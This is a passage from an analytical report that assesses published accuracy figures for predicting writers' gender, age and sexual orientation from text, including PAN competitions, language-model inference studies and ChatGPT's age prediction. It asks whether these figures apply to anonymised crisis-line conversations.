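Cahn contrasts the 83% average accuracy for social media with a result of 55.6%, as a sign of how hard the task can be. The lower figure comes from one of the weakest entries in a 2015 competition, by a team in Pakistan that tried to tell men from women by their tweets. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Most of the other teams did far better on the same tweets, so this result alone is not a reason to rule out trying to predict gender from scrubbed crisis messages.

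### Where the 55.6% comes from

The figure came from topic modelling, which groups words that tend to occur together into themes and describes each writer by their mix of themes. Iqbal, Ashraf and Nawab (2015), in *Predicting an Author's Demographics from Text using Topic Modeling Approach*, entered this method in that year's PAN, the annual author-profiling competition. Rangel, Celli and colleagues (2015) report the results of all 22 teams in *Overview of the 3rd Author Profiling Task at PAN 2015*.

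The English test set consisted of 142 Twitter users, 71 women and 71 men, who had reported their own gender. Iqbal and colleagues classified 79 correctly (55.6%) and ranked 20th. The two teams below them each classified exactly 50% correctly. Teams in the middle of the ranking scored around 74%, and the two best teams each classified 122 users correctly (85.9%).

With only 142 people in the test, chance could have affected the scores considerably. The 95% confidence interval for Iqbal and colleagues' result of 55.6% runs from about 47% to 64%, so the result is indistinguishable from guessing. The interval for the best teams runs from about 79% to 91%. The 55.6% therefore reflects the failure of one method and does not indicate how much gender information the tweets contained.

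Another number from the same competition is easy to misread. On its results page, PAN's *Author Profiling 2015* (2015), the winning team has a score of 0.8404 under the heading "Avg. Accuracy". That looks like 84% of users classified correctly, but it is a blend of several tasks:

score = ((1 − error in predicting personality) + share of users with both age and gender right) ÷ 2

In English, the winners got both age and gender right for 72.5% of users and had a personality error of 0.144, for a combined score of (0.856 + 0.725) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.79. The 0.8404 is the average of these scores over four languages, two of which had no age task. It is close to the team's accuracy for gender in English only by coincidence.

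### What the competitions found

PAN's organisers give every team the same training data: texts by people whose gender is on record. The teams submit their software, and the organisers run it on texts by people whose writing the teams have not seen. No team can choose an easier test set or leave out difficult cases, so the results are much easier to compare than those of the separate Twitter studies.

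The organisers also include equal numbers of men and women, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and a program that always answers "female" scores only 50%.

The gender tasks began in 2013 and changed every year. In 2016, the teams trained on tweets, but the test used a different type of text. The table gives the top results for English from the rounds that used a single type of text for both training and testing.

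| Year | People tested and what they wrote | Best accuracy for gender |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3,376 people, social media posts | 54.2% |
| 2014 | 78 bloggers, up to 25 posts each | 67.9% |
| 2014 | 1,642 hotel reviewers, 1.3 reviews each on average | 72.6% |
| 2014 | 154 Twitter users, up to 1,000 tweets each | 73.4% |
| 2015 | 142 Twitter users | 85.9% |
| 2017 | Twitter users | 82.3% |
| 2018 | Twitter users, 100 tweets each | 82.2% |

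The first row gives more reason for pessimism than anything Iqbal and colleagues found. *Overview of the 2nd Author Profiling Task at PAN 2014* (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2014) reports that ten teams tried to predict gender from the social media posts, and none scored more than about four percentage points above chance on a test set of 3,376 people. The organisers also reran several programs from the year before, and the best reached 54.4%. With this many people and methods, neither bad luck nor a single flawed approach can explain the poor results.

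It is not clear why accuracy was low. A shortage of text is unlikely to be the reason, because the organisers kept only people whose posts averaged more than 100 words. They also removed accounts by hand that looked fake, such as those that repeatedly sold the same product, but some remaining accounts may have been labelled with the wrong gender. On Spanish posts, the best team reached 68.4%, probably because Spanish marks gender in its grammar.

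Gender was far easier to predict from hotel reviews, even though most people had written only one. Reviews often mention who the writer travelled with, and mentioning a husband or wife is a strong clue to the writer's gender. The best result for Twitter users was less than one percentage point higher, although they had written vastly more. The organisers had selected these users for their influence in fields such as energy, banking and the car industry, and men and women who tweet about the same industry may well sound more alike than men and women in general. In 2014, topic seems to have mattered at least as much as the amount of text.

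The Twitter results were higher from 2015, but they did not keep rising. The fall from 85.9% in 2015 to about 82% later may not be meaningful, because the 2015 test was so small. *Overview of the 6th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2018* (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2018) gives the firmest figures. Using only the text, 23 teams averaged 76.9% in English. The top three scored between 81.2% and 82.2%, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The organisers also ran a basic program that only counted the 5,000 most common words, and it scored 74.1%, about eight points below the best team.

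Scores varied as widely between teams as in earlier years. In the full results in PAN's *Author Profiling 2018* (2018), the lowest English score was 55.2%, almost the same as Iqbal and colleagues' three years earlier, and the highest was 85.8%. Someone could cite either figure selectively to make prediction look poor or good. The top team also used the pictures people had posted, however, and its score from text alone was 79.7%.

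Some of the remaining errors in 2018 may be errors in the labels, because the organisers had inferred people's gender themselves. Even so, about 82% was a fair summary of how accurately software could predict gender at the time from 100 English tweets per person.

### What the software picked up

The program that won in 2017 was simple. Basile, Dwyer and colleagues (2017), in *N-GrAM*, counted single words, pairs of words and strings of three to five characters, and weighted the counts with a version of TF-IDF. A linear support vector machine then gave each item a positive or negative weight and added up the results. They tried many refinements, including grammatical labels, lists of emojis and extra data from earlier years, but nearly all made the results worse.

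They also looked at the words that men and women used at different rates. "League" and "chelsea" were typical of men, and "kitten", "mom", "sister" and "chocolate" of women. Most of these words are about interests and family life. Other useful clues, such as hashtags and the names of television programmes, were specific to a particular time or to Twitter. Basile and colleagues suspected that such clues would not work elsewhere, and a test between two years of PAN data supported this. A program trained on the 2016 data correctly predicted the gender of 75.4% of the 2017 users, and one trained on the 2017 data did so for 70% of the 2016 users. A similar program trained and tested on 2017 data scored about 82%, so a year's difference in the data lowered accuracy by between 6 and 12 points.

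Another experiment by Basile and colleagues has some bearing on scrubbed messages, because scrubbing targets the names of people and places, which usually begin with a capital letter. A basic version of the program was right about 81.6% of users when given all the text, and 80.2% when given only the words that began with a capital, so those words carry a lot of information. With only the words that began with a lower-case letter, accuracy was 77.6%, a drop of four points, even though removing every capitalised word is far cruder than scrubbing.

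This is mildly reassuring about how scrubbing affects a gender classifier, at least when there is plenty of text. However, a texter's own first name would be a much stronger clue than the average capitalised word in a tweet.

### How much writing it takes

One message seldom contains much evidence of the writer's gender, but weak clues add up. Suppose that each message points to the right gender 55% of the time, that the messages are independent evidence, and that the software chooses the gender most of them point to.

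| Messages | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 41 | 74% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | over 99% |

Real results follow the early part of this pattern. In Burger and colleagues' Twitter study, using all of a person's tweets instead of one raised accuracy by nearly eight percentage points. Rangel and colleagues cite a study that predicted gender with 72.1% accuracy from blog segments of only 15 words, while earlier studies with texts of at least 250 words reached about 80%. Those studies used different writers and methods, so the comparison is loose, but longer texts again gave higher accuracy.

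The pattern does not hold for large amounts of text. The influential Twitter users of 2014 had up to 1,000 tweets each, and nobody classified more than 73.4% of them correctly. The arithmetic fails because one person's messages are not independent. A woman who tweets about football on Monday will probably do so again on Saturday, and the second tweet will mislead the software in the same way as the first. More text helps to establish how a person writes, but if that person writes in a way the software associates with the other gender, it strengthens the wrong prediction.

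Shout conversations are not especially short compared with the texts in these studies. Most run to several hundred words, including the volunteer's messages and the automated ones. Many texters must have written a couple of hundred words, well above the 15-word segments that gave 72.1%. If gender turns out to be hard to predict from crisis conversations, a shortage of text is unlikely to be the main reason.

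### Language models that need no training examples

All of these programs had to learn from hundreds or thousands of people whose gender was known. Large language models can attempt the task without such examples because they have already learned a lot from their training text about who tends to write what. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested nine of them on 520 public Reddit profiles. Across eight attributes, including age, income and location, the models' first answers were correct up to about 85% of the time.

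GPT-4's accuracy for sex on the Reddit profiles was higher still, at about 98%. That figure is calculated from a later paper by the same group, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024), *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, which reports that GPT-4 was right 92.8% of the time on a new dataset, five points less than on Reddit.

GPT-4's 98% accuracy is not directly comparable with PAN's 82%, because the two tests included different groups of people. The Reddit profiles didn't record the user's sex, so the researchers read the comments and assigned a label where they could, which was for 311 of the 520 people. They also rated how hard each label was to infer, on a scale of 1 to 5, and 233 of the 311 got a 1 or a 2. The 98% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with human readers about people whose sex those readers could infer from their comments.

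If GPT-4 was right for 98% of those 311 people and could only guess for the other 209, it would be right for about 305 of the first group and 104 of the second, or 79% of everyone. It may well do better than guessing on the 209, but nobody can tell because the researchers could not label them. How much better 98% is than simple guessing also depends on how many of the 311 were men.

Staab and colleagues also ran GPT-4 on PAN's 2018 test and report that it beat all earlier systems by a significant margin. The best of those had scored 82.2% from English text, so GPT-4, which had no training for the task, must have scored higher. This result is better evidence of real progress than the 98%, because the PAN organisers chose people without regard to how revealing their tweets were.

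The newer dataset, SynthPAI, contains no real people. Yukhymenko and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent 300 people, each with a matching writing style, and then had language models write 7,823 forum comments in those roles. They wanted to give researchers data they could share without exposing anyone's private life. Human judges could tell the comments from real ones only 51.9% of the time. But SynthPAI favours the software as a test of gender prediction, because the models were instructed, as real people are not, to write comments that strongly reflected their assigned person, and the researchers kept a label only if a reader could infer it. A high score therefore partly measures how well one language model detects another's imitation of a woman's writing.

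### Newer tests on real writing

Real texts with reliable labels remain scarce, as *Beyond PII* (2025) points out, and several recent results that seem to be about gender measure something else. *GraphProfiler* (2026) describes a system that links each prediction to the posts it is based on. The system was right 86.7% of the time on SynthPAI and 84.6% on PANDORA, a collection of Reddit posts, but both figures pool several attributes, so neither is an accuracy for gender. When the researchers deleted the posts that the system had cited, its success fell much more than when they deleted the same number at random. Its predictions therefore depended heavily on a few revealing posts, whereas Basile and colleagues combined thousands of faint clues.

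*Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) examined real letters for applicants to a medical residency programme. The researchers replaced all names and pronouns with female ones, then trained models to predict whether the applicant was a man or a woman. The models were right 63% of the time. When the researchers also masked the remaining words that most strongly indicated gender, accuracy fell only to 60%.

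About 69% of the applicants in the data were men, so if the test letters had the same mix, answering "male" every time would have beaten the 63% accuracy that they call well above chance. The models had still learned something, because their F1 score, averaged over the two genders, was 57%, whereas always answering "male" would give about 41%. They were predicting the gender of the person described, not of the writer, so the study is better evidence of how doctors praise men and women than of how men and women write.

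The most informative recent test on real writing is therefore Zaman and Garimella's analysis of ChatGPT histories with people's descriptions of themselves removed. Their language model recognised men far more often than women, and its balanced accuracy works out at about 70%, against 50% for guessing. This 2026 model had far more messages per person than the word-counting programs of 2018, which had 100 tweets, but it did worse.

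Two differences probably account for most of that gap. The tweets still contained whatever people had said about themselves, and a question to a chatbot about a spreadsheet reveals less about a person than a tweet about their weekend. The model's bias towards "male" would also distort any count of men and women based on its answers. The best available figures for gender range from about 70%, for people who have not described themselves, to above 82% for ordinary tweets.

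### The objection that gender is not a pattern of words

Some linguists think this whole line of research rests on a mistake. In 2014 Bamman and colleagues, who had studied about 14,000 Twitter users, argued that gender is not a fixed pattern of words, and that an average difference between men and women conceals many ways of writing within each group. In the same year, Nguyen and colleagues drew attention to people whose writing does not match what readers expect of their gender. The word "Chelsea" in Basile and colleagues' data illustrates the problem, because it is a sign of an interest in football, which plenty of women have.

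Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, summarises a related argument from the work of the linguist Jack Grieve. Grieve argues that writers differ because they use slightly different registers, meaning styles suited to an occasion, such as formal or chatty, and not because each demographic group has its own dialect. If he is right, a gender classifier succeeds on social media partly because men and women there are doing different things with their writing, and it would have fewer differences to detect if they were all doing the same thing.

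Lee's experiment shows how a model can mistake how formally someone writes for a sign of who they are. Three students had handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness: a male student aged 17, a woman aged 28 and a man aged 45. The youngest wrote the most formal and cautious answer. In July 2026 Lee asked six language models to match each answer to its writer. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 each gave the 17-year-old's answer to the woman in 25 of 42 trials, and Grok 4.5 did so in 22 of 42. Random matching would make this mistake about a third of the time. Claude Fable 5 made it in 3 of 36 trials.

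Age may explain this better than gender does, since the woman was the younger of the two adults among the options. The experiment used only three texts, which Lee selected because they defied expectations, so it can't show how often such errors happen in general. It does give a reason not to trust a model's stated confidence. The three weakest models gave average confidence ratings of between 73% and 88%, and for five of the six models, higher confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or associated with wrong answers. GPT-5.6 Sol refused to answer in 15 sessions, sometimes on the ground that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous sample.

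The usual reply to the linguists is that a difference can be useful for prediction without being fixed or universal. For example, Basile and colleagues took the word counts from Bamman and colleagues' study and marked each word as male or female according to which group used it more. They then classified the English-speaking users in the 2017 competition by which kind of word they used more often. This crude count, with no further training, classified 71.2% of them correctly. The averages from one set of Twitter users evidently held for another set several years later.

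The same experiment also supports the objection. If 71.2% of people used more of the words typical of their own gender, then nearly 29% used more of the words typical of the other, leaving aside any errors in the labels. That is too many people to treat as exceptions. Software has become more accurate since then, but the people it still misclassifies are disproportionately those who do not write or live as people of their gender are expected to.

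Software that labelled individual texters would therefore repeatedly misjudge the same kinds of people. People who are neither men nor women would fare worst. A program built for the PAN tasks, which accepted only "male" or "female" as an answer, would mislabel everyone in this group.

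## Predicting age and sexual orientation from text

Age should be easier to infer from messages than gender, because people's stage of life determines much of what they write about, and most people reach each stage at roughly the same age. Exams, teachers and parental curfews are part of daily life for most 15-year-olds, whether boys or girls, but for few 45-year-olds. Slang is also a clue, because each generation picks up its own words in its teens and keeps some of them, but slang goes out of date faster than topics such as homework.

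### What the age studies found

The 2017 review by Cesare and colleagues includes 44 studies that predicted age, most of them from text. Studies that used only people's posts had an average accuracy of 76%, against 72% for those that added profile or network information. The extra information had helped in predicting gender, probably because a profile reveals more about gender than about age. Someone called John is almost certainly male but could be 20 or 70. Photographs are also only a rough guide to age. In one study, the facial recognition service Face++ came within three years of the age in a user's profile for only 25% of users, and within 11 years for 75%.

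The extra information probably did not make the predictions worse. The two averages come from different studies, with different users and age groups, and some researchers may have used profiles because posts alone had not worked. Still, the comparison suggests that predicting age from text alone loses little accuracy, so the lack of names and pictures should matter less to Shout for age than for gender.

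Whether text reveals age better than gender is less clear. Cesare and colleagues call gender the easiest trait to infer, but their ranking includes studies that used names. A fairer test would predict both traits from the same writing, as one of the blog studies described in *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) did. Its software put 76.1% of blogs in the right one of three age groups and got the blogger's gender right 80.5% of the time. Always choosing the largest age group would have scored 42.7%, so for age the software avoided 58% of the errors that this guess makes:

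(76.1 − 42.7) ÷ (100 − 42.7) ≈ 0.58

If half the bloggers were women, the same calculation gives 61% for gender. On this evidence, the blogs revealed about as much about one trait as the other.

The clues to age may also depend heavily on people choosing what to write about. *Too good to be true?* (2020) compared abusive and non-abusive writing by counting words in LIWC categories, which sort words into grammatical and psychological types. Women used more pronouns and verbs than men in both kinds of writing, but no category was significantly linked to age in either. The best age predictions were off by an average of 9.1 years for non-abusive writing and 10.0 years for abusive writing. That may be hardly better than guessing. If people's ages were spread evenly from 20 to 60, guessing 40 every time would be off by 10 years on average.

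Texters write about whatever is troubling them, so their messages should contain more clues to their stage of life than insults to strangers, which are unlikely to mention homework or pensions.

### Why the number of age groups matters

Cesare and colleagues also averaged the age results by the number of groups that the software had to choose from. They used the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity:

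F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

The average was 0.91 for two groups (such as under and over 20), 0.73 for three and 0.71 for four.

The two-group software was not necessarily any better at judging age. For example, a program might always misjudge age by exactly five years, guessing too high half the time and too low the other half. Suppose it is tested on people whose ages are spread evenly between 10 and 50. If the only boundary is at 30, the program can misclassify only people between 25 and 35, who are a quarter of the total, and it misclassifies half of them, giving an error rate of 12.5%. Each further boundary adds another 12.5 percentage points.

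| Equal-sized groups | Program's accuracy | Accuracy from giving the same answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 87.5% | 50% |
| Three | 75% | 33% |
| Four | 62.5% | 25% |

The program is the same in every row, and its lead over guessing hardly changes. Only the question gets harder.

All of this program's errors involve people within five years of a boundary, so researchers could raise its score by leaving those people out. Without anyone aged 25 to 35, the two-group accuracy would be 100%. The blog study with 76.1% accuracy used the age groups 13–17, 23–27 and 33–47, which left out everyone aged 18 to 22 or 28 to 32. It therefore provides no evidence on whether software can tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

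A crisis line cannot leave out people whose ages are close to the boundary between two categories. Liu and colleagues' category of "13 or under" depends on telling 13-year-olds from 14-year-olds. Almost two thirds of Shout's survey respondents were between 14 and 24, so a boundary at 18 would split its largest group of users.

Unequal group sizes can also inflate scores on a two-way test. If 90% of users are over 20, a program that labels everyone "over 20" has an F1 of 0.95 for that group, even though it identifies no one under 20. An average of 0.91 is therefore hard to interpret without the base rates and the F1 for each group.

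Predicting age in years avoids having to choose boundaries between age groups. In the few studies that tried it, the correlation between predicted and true ages averaged 0.73. If the users' ages had a standard deviation of 10 years, the typical error would still be about seven years. This could be good enough to compare the average ages of two large groups of texters, but many 17-year-olds would be misclassified as adults.

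There is least evidence for older people, because most of the studies capped their predictions at an age between 30 and 40. Even within that range, software in another blog study misclassified many people in their thirties as being in their twenties. Zaman and Garimella's language model underestimated ages even more, and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over.

### How ChatGPT decides who is under 18

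Age prediction is now used outside research. OpenAI announced in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it would estimate whether each ChatGPT user was over or under 18, and warned that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle. It began the rollout in January 2026.

The system relies on much more than words. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics that people talk about. A prediction can override the date of birth given at sign-up, and it can change as the account is used.

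According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company now automatically places anyone its system estimates to be under 18 in ChatGPT for Teens, which has tighter limits on sensitive content. If the system is unsure, OpenAI treats the user as under 18. The company has chosen a cut-off that catches more minors but also restricts more adults.

An adult mistakenly treated as a teenager keeps the account and receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. They can do this through Persona, an outside company, using a live selfie, a government identity document or, in some countries, both. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the selfie or document. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI concedes that asking adults for identification compromises their privacy, but argues that protecting teenagers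 justifies it.

OpenAI gives no error rate in any of these documents, and the only figure comes from the press. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, says the system misclassified roughly 12% of minors as adults "at times". With about 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that rate would mean some 12 million people. The system may have improved since, and without OpenAI's test data outsiders cannot tell how the company arrived at the figure or which ages the system misclassified.

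There is no comparable figure for adults whom the system mistakes for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from such adults, some of whom objected to sending a selfie to a company they had been paying, and similar complaints about YouTube and Instagram. These complaints show that the mistake happens, but not how often. Even a low error rate could affect many people. If ChatGPT has around 900 million adult users, 1% of them is nine million.

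*ChatGPT for Teens*, from the Youth AI Safety Institute at the American charity Common Sense Media, describes an independent test of whether the system misses minors. The institute's testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and wrote as if they were in their early teens. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT did not move any of the accounts to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13.

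ChatGPT acknowledged in its replies that the user was 13, so the language model had picked up the stated age, but the system did not change the account's category in response. A test of a few accounts over a week is too small to give an error rate, and OpenAI's system might have reacted to a longer history. Still, a tool that does nothing when a user says "I'm 13" is missing the easiest cases, and anyone who evaluates a similar tool for a crisis line should test those first.

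OpenAI's system is a poor model for a crisis line in other ways. It uses account history, which a first-time texter does not have. A ChatGPT user can dispute the label by sending a selfie, but a service that promises anonymity could hardly ask that of someone in distress.

### Sexual orientation from Likes, friends and faces

The best-known studies predicting sexual orientation used data other than writing. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 volunteers. Likes are a public record of the pages, bands, brands and other things a person has approved of. They reported that their model could tell gay men from straight men in 88% of cases and lesbians from straight women in 75%.

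Those percentages are AUCs, not accuracy rates. They measure how often the model would give the gay person the higher score in a random pair of one gay and one straight person. Someone trying to label individuals doesn't have such pairs to compare. Suppose a cut-off gave a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, which is about what an AUC of 0.88 would typically permit. Among 1,000 men of whom 50 were gay, the model would flag 40 gay men and 190 straight men, so about five in six of those flagged would be straight.

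The result is still striking because fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked explicitly gay pages, so the model relied mostly on tastes that individually reveal little. Text messages don't provide a comparable list of tastes. A Facebook user may have collected hundreds of Likes over years, while someone who texts Shout about a panic attack may never mention what music they like.

In 2009 Jernigan and Mistree found that the share of a man's Facebook friends who identified as gay was a strong clue to his own orientation. Their method needs a list of friends and those friends' declared orientations, and Shout has neither.

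Photographs have attracted the most attention. *A Replication Study* (2019) concludes that machine learning models can predict sexual orientation from facial images. It also reports mixed results for people attempting the same task. In one experiment, people did better than chance after seeing a photograph for only 50 milliseconds. People also did better than chance in a 2013 study of dating-profile photographs, but not in a 2015 study of such photographs.

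Doing better than chance is a low standard. In an experiment by Olivola and Todorov, people assumed that 90% of the population was heterosexual, but answered "heterosexual" only 60% of the time when judging photographs. If 90% of the people in the photographs were heterosexual, at least three quarters of the "not heterosexual" answers were wrong.

The research behind the accuracy figures for gender and age is of little use for sexual orientation. Cesare and colleagues did not review studies of it, and Yukhymenko and colleagues note that the PAN competitions usually cover only gender and age. Yukhymenko and colleagues mention sexual orientation as an example of personal data, but neither they nor Staab and colleagues included it among the eight attributes they tested.

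GPT-4's 98% for sex on Reddit therefore has no counterpart for orientation in that research. A language model can certainly recognise that someone who writes "I came out as gay last year" is gay, but those tests do not measure how well it could infer the orientation of someone who never mentions it. There is little text-only evidence on orientation in all of this work, so Cahn had no established score to aim for when predicting it from Shout's conversations, and simple guessing is the natural comparison.

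### What an orientation label records

Everyone has a true age, even if they lie about it, but sexual orientation depends on how people describe themselves, and many do not have a settled answer. *In your own words* (2026) used software to find the themes in free-text survey answers about sexual orientation. Some people wrote that they were questioning or confused. Others were uncomfortable with labels, distinguished romantic from sexual orientation, or declined to say. A tick-box survey turns all of these answers into a category or a blank, and a classifier then treats the category as correct.

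The categories also have to be grouped before software can learn from them, and each way of grouping them has a drawback. A classifier that only distinguishes gay and lesbian people from heterosexual people would ignore the 27.1% of Shout's survey respondents who gave some other answer, most of whom were bisexual or pansexual. Leaving them out, like leaving gaps between age groups, removes many of the harder cases, so the classifier would score higher in testing than in use.

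The alternative is to put everyone who did not choose "heterosexual" into one group. That group would include a married bisexual man, a lesbian of 16 and a student who is unsure of her orientation. They may have little in common in their style or subjects, except when they discuss their orientation. A classifier trained on such a group would probably learn to detect that discussion. It could then flag a straight father who texts about his worries for his gay son, and miss a bisexual woman who texts only about her debts.

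Labels can also go out of date. Cahn applied each texter's single survey answer to all their conversations, so someone who answered "not sure" in 2018 and came out a year later would keep the same label.

Concealment is a harder problem than any of these because it affects both the training and the test. In an invented group of 1,000 survey respondents, 200 are gay or bisexual, but only 120 of them say so and the other 80 answer "straight". A classifier flags 90 of the 120 who were open and 20 of the 80 who were not. Its measured sensitivity is 90 out of 120, or 75%, but its true sensitivity is 110 out of 200, or 55%. The test also counts the 20 correct flags among the 80 who answered "straight" as false alarms.

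The measured sensitivity would still be 75% if the 80 skipped the question instead of giving a false answer, because the test would then leave them out.

Training adds to the problem because the classifier learns what gay and bisexual people write only from those who are willing to tell a survey their orientation. These people may be more likely to mention a partner's gender, an ex of the same sex or a Pride march, so the classifier learns to rely on such mentions. When people who conceal their orientation answer "straight", it also learns to associate their writing with straight people. It may therefore detect openness more than orientation. The same objection applies to the Facebook research, which took its labels from what users had put on their profiles.

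This problem may affect an anonymous crisis line such as Shout less than it affects Facebook. Someone who hides their orientation from family and friends might tell a volunteer they will never meet, and might then answer the survey honestly. Shout's labels could therefore include people whom studies of public profiles would miss.

Researchers do not know how many texters still withhold their sexual orientation, and better software cannot solve this problem, because checking a classifier on these texters would require knowing the orientation they have chosen not to reveal. Researchers could ask again later, when some may have become more open, but an anonymous service has no good way to do that, and those who had come out by then might differ from those who had not.

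## Why a social-media accuracy figure does not carry over to a crisis line

An accuracy figure describes how well a classifier did on particular people and texts. The same classifier can score differently if either changes. Most published figures can't be used to estimate how much, because researchers usually train and test on parts of a single collection. Measuring the effect of a change in the writing requires training a classifier on one type of text and testing it on another.

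### Training on tweets and testing on something else

PAN's organisers ran this experiment in 2016 with 22 teams, who entered programs that had learned from tweets (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016*, 2016). The English training data came from 428 Twitter users, half men and half women, with up to 1,000 tweets each. The teams knew that the test would involve another type of text, but not which type. The rules on PAN's *Author Profiling 2016* (2016) limited them to the text of the tweets, so names and profiles could not affect the result.

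A preliminary round tested the English programs on social media posts by 348 people, and the final round used blogs by 78 people. Both sets of writers came from the 2014 competition, in which teams trained and tested their programs on the same type of text. The best scores from the two years are therefore roughly comparable.

| Task | Trained on the same type of text (2014) | Trained on tweets (2016) |
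|---|---|---|
| Gender, English social media posts | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| Gender, English blogs | 67.9% | 75.6% |
| Gender, Spanish social media posts | 68.4% | 70.3% |
| Age, English social media posts | 36.5% | 38.8% |
| Age, Spanish social media posts | 48.9% | 35.9% |

Only the last row shows a clear loss, and it is based on 64 people. For English blogs, training on tweets gave a better result for gender, and most teams also beat the best 2014 score for age. These results don't show that tweets are better training data than blogs, because the gender gain was only six people out of 78 and different teams took part in the two years.

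The choice of test mattered much more. A program from Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf had the best gender score on the English blogs, 75.6%, but was right about only 50.3% of the people in the social media test. Training on tweets probably doesn't explain the low score, since programs trained on social media posts did hardly better than chance on such posts in 2014.

The age scores look low partly because there were five age groups to choose from. Even so, a program that put every blogger in the 35–49 group would have been right 41% of the time. The best team reached 59.0%, but only eight of the 21 teams that attempted the English blogs beat 41%.

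The Dutch results were worse. Teams trained their programs on tweets, then had to predict the gender of 500 students from reviews the students had written. The best score was 61.8%, and 13 of 18 teams did worse than a baseline that guessed at random and happened to get 53%. The University of Groningen's program, which won the competition overall, was right about half the time.

PAN's English test also had an advantage over a crisis line, because the type of text changed but the type of person stayed much the same. The organisers chose the bloggers by the same method as the Twitter users, starting from public LinkedIn profiles.

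### Larger losses in other tests

Chen, Roth and Falenska (2024), in *What Can Go Wrong in Authorship Profiling*, used two collections of English text, blogs from 2004 and online conversations from PAN's 2013 competition. They trained seven classifiers on each collection and tested them on both. The table gives the results for RoBERTa, a transformer that was the best of the seven at predicting gender. Random guessing would be right half the time for gender and a third of the time for the three age groups.

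| Tested on | Gender, trained on the same collection | Gender, trained on the other | Age, trained on the same collection | Age, trained on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 79% | 69% | 76% | 38% |
| Conversations | 64% | 55% | 65% | 37% |

Gender accuracy fell by about ten points, and age accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. Chen and colleagues also examined how features of style, such as word length and emotional vocabulary, were related to gender, and many of the links held in only one collection. For example, words with more syllables were associated with men in the blogs but not in the conversations.

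The collapse for age may be weak evidence about crisis messages. The most common subject in the 2013 conversations was websites and marketing, and the second for most groups was shoes and handbags, so many of the posts were probably advertising. An advertisement for handbags is unlikely to reveal whether its writer is 17 or 35, whereas a message about exams might. The advertising could also explain the poor gender scores on PAN's English social media posts, which came from the same collection.

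For other languages, *ABI Neural Ensemble Model for Gender Prediction* (2019) reports accuracy of 65% to 93% in Russian and 51% to 64% in Italian, depending on the type of text. Dutch is a better guide to English because its grammar also very rarely reveals the writer's gender. *Overview of the Cross-Genre Gender Prediction Shared Task on Dutch at CLIN29*, by Haagsma, Kreutz and colleagues, describes a task in which teams trained systems on two of three types of text (tweets, YouTube comments and news articles) and tested them on the third. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports that the winners reached only 53% to 58% accuracy.

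Meier, Boland and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Generalization in Author Profiling*. They trained RoBERTa on PAN's 2014 data, and it predicted gender with 68% accuracy on the 2017 data. The best team in 2017, which had trained on data from that year, scored 82.3%. The comparison is rough, but it fits the conclusion of *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of the field, that gender models usually do worse on a new dataset but still better than chance.

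### What else changes on a crisis line

These experiments mainly changed the type of text. Moving from Twitter to Shout changes several other things at once, and a reader can look for signs of each in a published study.

Shout's messages come without names or profiles, so accuracy that depended on those details will fall, especially for gender. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, software that already had people's names and profile descriptions predicted gender with about 95% accuracy, and adding a tweet made hardly any difference. For age, adding one tweet raised accuracy from 44% to 51%. A text-only score for the same people would be more relevant to Shout.

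A conversation with a volunteer is also private, whereas most of the research used public posts. This difference could make accuracy higher or lower. Zaman and Garimella applied the same language model to ChatGPT conversations, Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories from the same 212 people in India. The F1 score for gender varied little, from 0.86 to 0.90, but for age it ranged from 0.39 for viewing histories to 0.54 for ChatGPT conversations. Because the people were the same, the difference must come from the records. Private conversation was the most revealing source for age, although people may not write to a chatbot as they would to a volunteer. A study's description of its data should make clear whether the texts were public and whether the classifier also had the other person's half of a dialogue.

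Accuracy improves with more text per person, up to a point. *GerAV* (2026) covers a related task, deciding whether two German texts have the same author. The best model stopped improving at around 500 words, and others matched it at about 1,000. Going by Cahn's character count, the average Shout conversation has only about 550 words between two people, so accuracy is likely to be somewhat lower than in studies that had hundreds of tweets per person. The best evidence would be a separate accuracy figure for people who wrote only a few hundred words.

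Texters also tend to write about the same subject, their distress, which could hide differences in interests that a classifier uses elsewhere. The best classifier in Chen and colleagues' study tended to mistake men who wrote about shoes or furniture for women, and women who wrote about games for men. *Hidden Signals in Language* (Agarwalla and Sayer, 2026) found that the accuracy of such predictions varied between Reddit communities, so the topic affects accuracy even within one website.

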